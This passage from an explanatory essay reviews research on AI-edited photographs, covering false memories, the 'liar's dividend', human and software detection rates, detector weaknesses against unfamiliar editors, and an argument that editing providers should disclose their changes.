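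*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an edited picture can change what people remember of the original. In the study, 200 people in the United States looked through 24 photographs for two minutes, then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Four groups of 50 then each saw a different second set. One group saw the same photographs again. Another saw them after the researchers had edited 12 of the 24 with Photoshop's AI tools, for example by changing a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle. The other two groups saw five-second AI videos, made from the original set for one group and from the edited set for the other.

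Participants then looked at a copy with the relevant part masked and answered questions about the original, such as whether the bride had been smiling. The table covers the 12 photographs that the researchers edited for some of the groups.

| What participants saw second | False memories, out of 12 | Share | Confidence in false memories, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.3 | 18.9% | 4.5 |
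| AI videos of the originals | 2.8 | 23.7% | 4.4 |
| Edited photographs | 3.8 | 31.4% | 5.0 |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 4.6 | 38.7% | 5.4 |

Edited photographs led to 1.67 times as many false memories as the originals, and videos made from the edited photographs led to 2.05 times as many. Only people who saw those videos were significantly more confident in their false memories than the control group. The type of edit also seemed to matter. The share of false memories rose from 19 to 42 percent when the researchers had changed a person, but only from 16 to 21 percent when they had changed an object.

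Every picture in the second set had the label "AI-enhanced image", so the label did not prevent the effect. The label may still have reduced the effect, but this can't be tested because no group saw the edited pictures without it. The label did not tell people what had changed.

Participants had about five seconds to view each photograph, none of which came from their own lives. People may remember their own weddings better than a stranger's. But in an earlier study that Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite, half the participants formed complete or partial false memories after seeing a fake photograph from their childhood. Those participants also did guided imagery exercises over three interviews, which put far more pressure on them than looking through a family album would.

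An edited picture can also deceive the user who asked for the edit. A couple who remove a stranger from a wedding picture know about the edit now, but in ten years they may remember the wedding as if the stranger had not been there. Pataranutaporn and colleagues expect people to forget their own edits eventually, but left this for future research. If they are right, carrying out a request well is not always enough to serve the person who made it, and an editor would serve the couple better by keeping the original beside the edited copy.

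A picture can also affect people who are not sure they believe it. In *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, Kang and Valadez (2025) combined 24 experiments involving 20,685 participants and found that deepfakes heightened emotions. Someone who doubts the tears in the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong may still react to them.

### Dismissing true evidence as fake

Convincing fakes also make it easier to deny genuine pictures. After police used violence in Catalonia in 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed images of it as "fake photos". Legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit a politician gets from such a denial the "liar's dividend".

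*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured this gain in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving a politician. Some then saw a statement from the politician falsely calling the story misinformation. One version of the statement stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, and another blamed political opponents.

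When the scandal was reported in writing, the two versions of the false claim raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with staying silent. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat more favourable. When the scandal was shown on video, only one of four tests found an effect. The false claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. In the experiment with the clearest question, they reduced the share of people who believed the scandal from 44 percent to about 35 percent, but earlier experiments found no reliable change in belief.

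It is unclear how much of this gain comes from AI. Calling a story misinformation worked better than apologising, but not significantly better than a plain denial, which politicians could make long before AI. In a further experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could eliminate the gain.

None of the experiments tested still photographs, and the researchers collected most of their data in 2021 and 2022. Viewers may have disbelieved denials of video evidence because they thought video was hard to fake at the time. If so, video evidence has probably become easier to deny since. This would most hurt people with genuine evidence, such as a protester photographed under a police officer's baton. An editor that makes undetectable changes can therefore harm people whose pictures nobody has edited.

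### What people notice

Most research on human detection uses wholly generated pictures or fake faces. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) combined 56 papers in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, reports that the 86,155 participants were right 55.5 percent of the time overall and 53.2 percent for images, which is not reliably better than guessing. Training, help from AI and similar measures raised overall accuracy to 65.1 percent. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues' 2026 review of studies on faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found 62.2 percent accuracy in experiments designed to improve detection.

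Practice alone seems to help less. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people had to tell difficult generated pictures from real photographs. On average they were right 54 percent of the time, and they improved little when they tried again.

Photographs with one small change are even harder to detect. Microsoft researchers ran an online game called "Real or Not", and *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 answers that 12,500 people gave in August 2024. Players were right 62 percent of the time overall, but less than half the time about real photographs in which AI had replaced one element. In those photographs, the software had usually tried to replace an object with another of the same description. A player who didn't notice that a lamp had been replaced with a similar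 one would wrongly think the photograph was unedited, but would still have a nearly accurate idea of the room.

The three pictures that players misjudged most often were all real. One photograph, of American troops in Afghanistan, had unnatural-looking light and colours, and only 12.6 percent of players recognised it as real. Telling people to be more suspicious could therefore make them reject more genuine photographs.

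Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, used webcams to track where 59 people looked while they judged whether photographs had AI edits. The edits were small or large, and plausible or implausible. In one picture of a bedroom, the software replaced a dog with a cat or a toaster. Participants looked at the changed area in 1,381 of 1,704 trials with edited pictures (81 percent), but correctly judged the picture edited in only 841 (49 percent). Large edits drew more looks in total. Implausible edits were no more likely to draw attention than plausible edits of the same size, but they roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer.

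This is bad for audiences because someone who wants to deceive them will choose a plausible change, such as adding tears to the face of a woman under arrest, which is more like the cat than the toaster. Deng's participants were also looking for edits, which people scrolling through the news usually are not. However, the study was small, and webcams track eyes imprecisely. The study also used FLUX.1 Fill, a 2024 tool that repaints a selected area, so it does not show how well people detect edits made by the newest tools.

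### How software looks for a local edit

Roca and colleagues recommended detection software as a remedy and reported that their detector was right more than 95 percent of the time. But finding a small edit is a different task from recognising a wholly generated picture.

A camera's sensor leaves faint noise with consistent statistics throughout a photograph. If somebody pastes in a figure from another picture, the noise inside the figure may not match the noise around it. JPEG compression, which most cameras and websites use, processes a picture in small blocks and leaves a regular pattern. Compressing a pasted figure an extra time, or resizing it to fit, disturbs that pattern.

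Older detectors measured such traces directly. Many newer ones use neural networks that learn from thousands of edited photographs in which researchers have marked the changed area. The network scores each part of a new picture to map suspect regions, then turns the map into one score for the whole picture.

To test the map, researchers compare it with the area that really changed:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|P \cap M|}{|P \cup M|}$$

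$P$ is the set of pixels the detector marked, and $M$ is the set the edit changed. The overlap is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If false tears cover 100 pixels and the detector marks 100 pixels, 50 of them on the tears, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or 33 percent.

Detectors can accurately map the edited parts of a picture when they have been trained on the editor that made the changes. *LocateEdit-Bench* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used four open editors to make 231,000 edits and trained detectors on examples from all four. The best detector's maps had an average overlap of 77 percent with the areas that had been edited. Detectors trained on pictures from only one editor did much worse on pictures from the others, and viewers seldom know which editor somebody used.

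### When the editor redraws everything

These clues largely disappear when an AI editor regenerates the whole picture instead of pasting in a patch. If the user removes the bystander from the protest photograph, noise and compression no longer distinguish the new pavement from the rest of the picture. The editor has changed every pixel, even though only a few show something different.

*Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 existing detectors and AI models on small and medium-sized edits made by Google's Nano Banana. It measured how often each one scored a random edited picture higher than a random untouched photograph. Guessing gives 50 percent, and none exceeded 58 percent.

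Training on Nano Banana's edits raised three of the detectors to between 98.7 and 100 percent, and a small AI model that the researchers trained reached 93.1 percent. To find out what the detectors had learned, Nguyen and colleagues combined edited pictures with the originals in two ways. They placed only the changed area into the untouched photograph, and they restored the original content of that area in the redrawn picture.

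| Detector, after training on Nano Banana's edits | Nano Banana's edits | Qwen's edits of the same photographs | Changed area in an untouched photograph | Redrawn picture with the change undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 94.1% | 41.2% | 71.9% | 82.4% |
| MVSS-Net | 100.0% | 69.0% | 92.1% | 98.5% |
| The researchers' own model | 78.8% | 66.9% | 63.8% | 69.9% |

All three detectors flagged a picture more easily when it had Nano Banana's redrawing without the change than when it had the change without the redrawing. They had mainly learned to recognise Nano Banana's work rather than the edit itself. Such a detector would probably also flag a holiday picture in which the user had asked Nano Banana only to correct the exposure. The researchers could not tell whether the trace the detectors picked up came from the redrawing, Google's invisible watermark or both.

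The trained detectors and models scored only 45 to 60 percent on pictures from 18 other editors. A provider can therefore train a good detector for its own editor's pictures, but that detector offers viewers little protection against pictures from other editors.

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DailyBench*, found similar gaps between editors. They tested 17 detectors on local edits by six current systems and averaged each detector's accuracy on real and edited pictures. The averages ranged from 50 to 71 percent. One detector, ForgeLens, scored 93 percent on edits by OpenAI's GPT-Image 2 but 53 percent on edits by Nano Banana 2.

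When Jiang and colleagues trained a detector called DINO-Det on more recent pictures, generated by a Qwen model, its accuracy on wholly generated pictures rose from 77 to 93 percent, but its accuracy on local edits stayed at about 58 percent. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) tested an off-the-shelf detector and found that it, too, recognised wholly generated pictures better than partly edited ones.

Ordinary resizing and compression seem to hurt detectors' accuracy less than an unfamiliar editor does. When Nguyen and colleagues resized and compressed every picture in the same way, TruFor still scored 96 percent on Nano Banana's edits. Jiang and colleagues tested compression only on wholly generated pictures. Heavy compression reduced their own detector's accuracy from 96 to 89 percent and that of another detector, LTD, from 93 to 78 percent.

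### Fifteen thousand honest photographs

Tests on pictures that people have shared give the best idea of how well detectors would work on a social network. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures from news sites, fact-checkers and social media, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tested 24 systems, including ten specialised visual detectors, which recognised an average of 28 percent of the AI pictures and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the genuine ones.

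The best system, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.8 Flash, detected 60 percent of the AI pictures and wrongly flagged 10 of the 638 genuine photographs, or 1.57 percent.

Suppose a social network ran this model on a million pictures, of which 10,000 were AI-made or AI-edited. The model would find 6,000 of them and miss 4,000. It would also flag about 15,500 of the 990,000 genuine photographs, so 72 percent of the flagged pictures would be genuine. The 6,000 correct flags could include harmless edits, because the test measures only whether somebody used AI.

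These error rates might be acceptable if a flag only sent a picture to a human reviewer. But if the network showed every flag to the public, anyone embarrassed by one of those 15,500 photographs would have an excuse to call it fake.

### Why the duty shifts to those who make the edit

The harder edits are to detect, the less reasonable it is to expect viewers to protect themselves. Someone who sees the picture of the colleague weeping at the protest has only the edited version, while the user knows that the tears are false. The provider has both versions, so it can find the change by comparing them, which is much easier than inferring it from the edited picture alone.

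A plausible edit is like rot behind a wall in a house for sale. A buyer who misses a hole in the roof may deserve some of the blame, but a seller who knows about the rot should disclose it because the buyer has no practical way to find it. The user who passes an edited picture off as authentic is the main wrongdoer, but the provider shares the duty to disclose the edit because it made the change and can easily record it. This is a stronger argument for disclosure than for refusal, since a viewer who knows about the edit no longer has to detect it.

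Forgers can still use an editor that adds no marks, and detectors do worst on unfamiliar editors. Mainstream providers should mark their edits anyway, because their users include people who would never search for a specialised forgery tool and people who mislead others without meaning to.

### Originals, rival witnesses and context

Defenders of user freedom can reply that these tests understate viewers' ability to detect edits, because people seldom have to judge a picture by its pixels alone. Yu and colleagues describe a photograph that somebody submitted to prove they had cleared a fire hazard. Two parked vehicles had been edited out, and the original photograph revealed the change. The researchers also linked 20 of their AI pictures to genuine photographs of the same event.

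The surrounding post also helps models recognise AI pictures. In a test by Yu and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 78 percent of 126 AI pictures with the surrounding text or other material and 60 percent without it. Knowledge of events can expose a fake as well. Another model, Kimi K3, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames partly because the sign had survived the wildfire.

People can also pool what they know. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines a Reddit forum where users discuss whether pictures are real. It cites research showing that people and software make different mistakes, and that groups can do better when they also have a detector's result.

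This is a good reply to the claim that undetectable edits will leave the public unable to know anything. It is less reassuring about how many fakes go undetected, because Yu and colleagues could include only pictures that somebody had already exposed or openly disclosed. They also note that a reporter may expose a small edit days after publication by finding the original. By then, some viewers may have formed a false memory that a correction does not remove.

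Some edited pictures are also easier than others to check against outside evidence. A president's rally has hundreds of cameras, and Levy Armstrong had both an unaltered official photograph and her husband's video. The colleague at the protest may appear in only one picture, which the user took and can delete.
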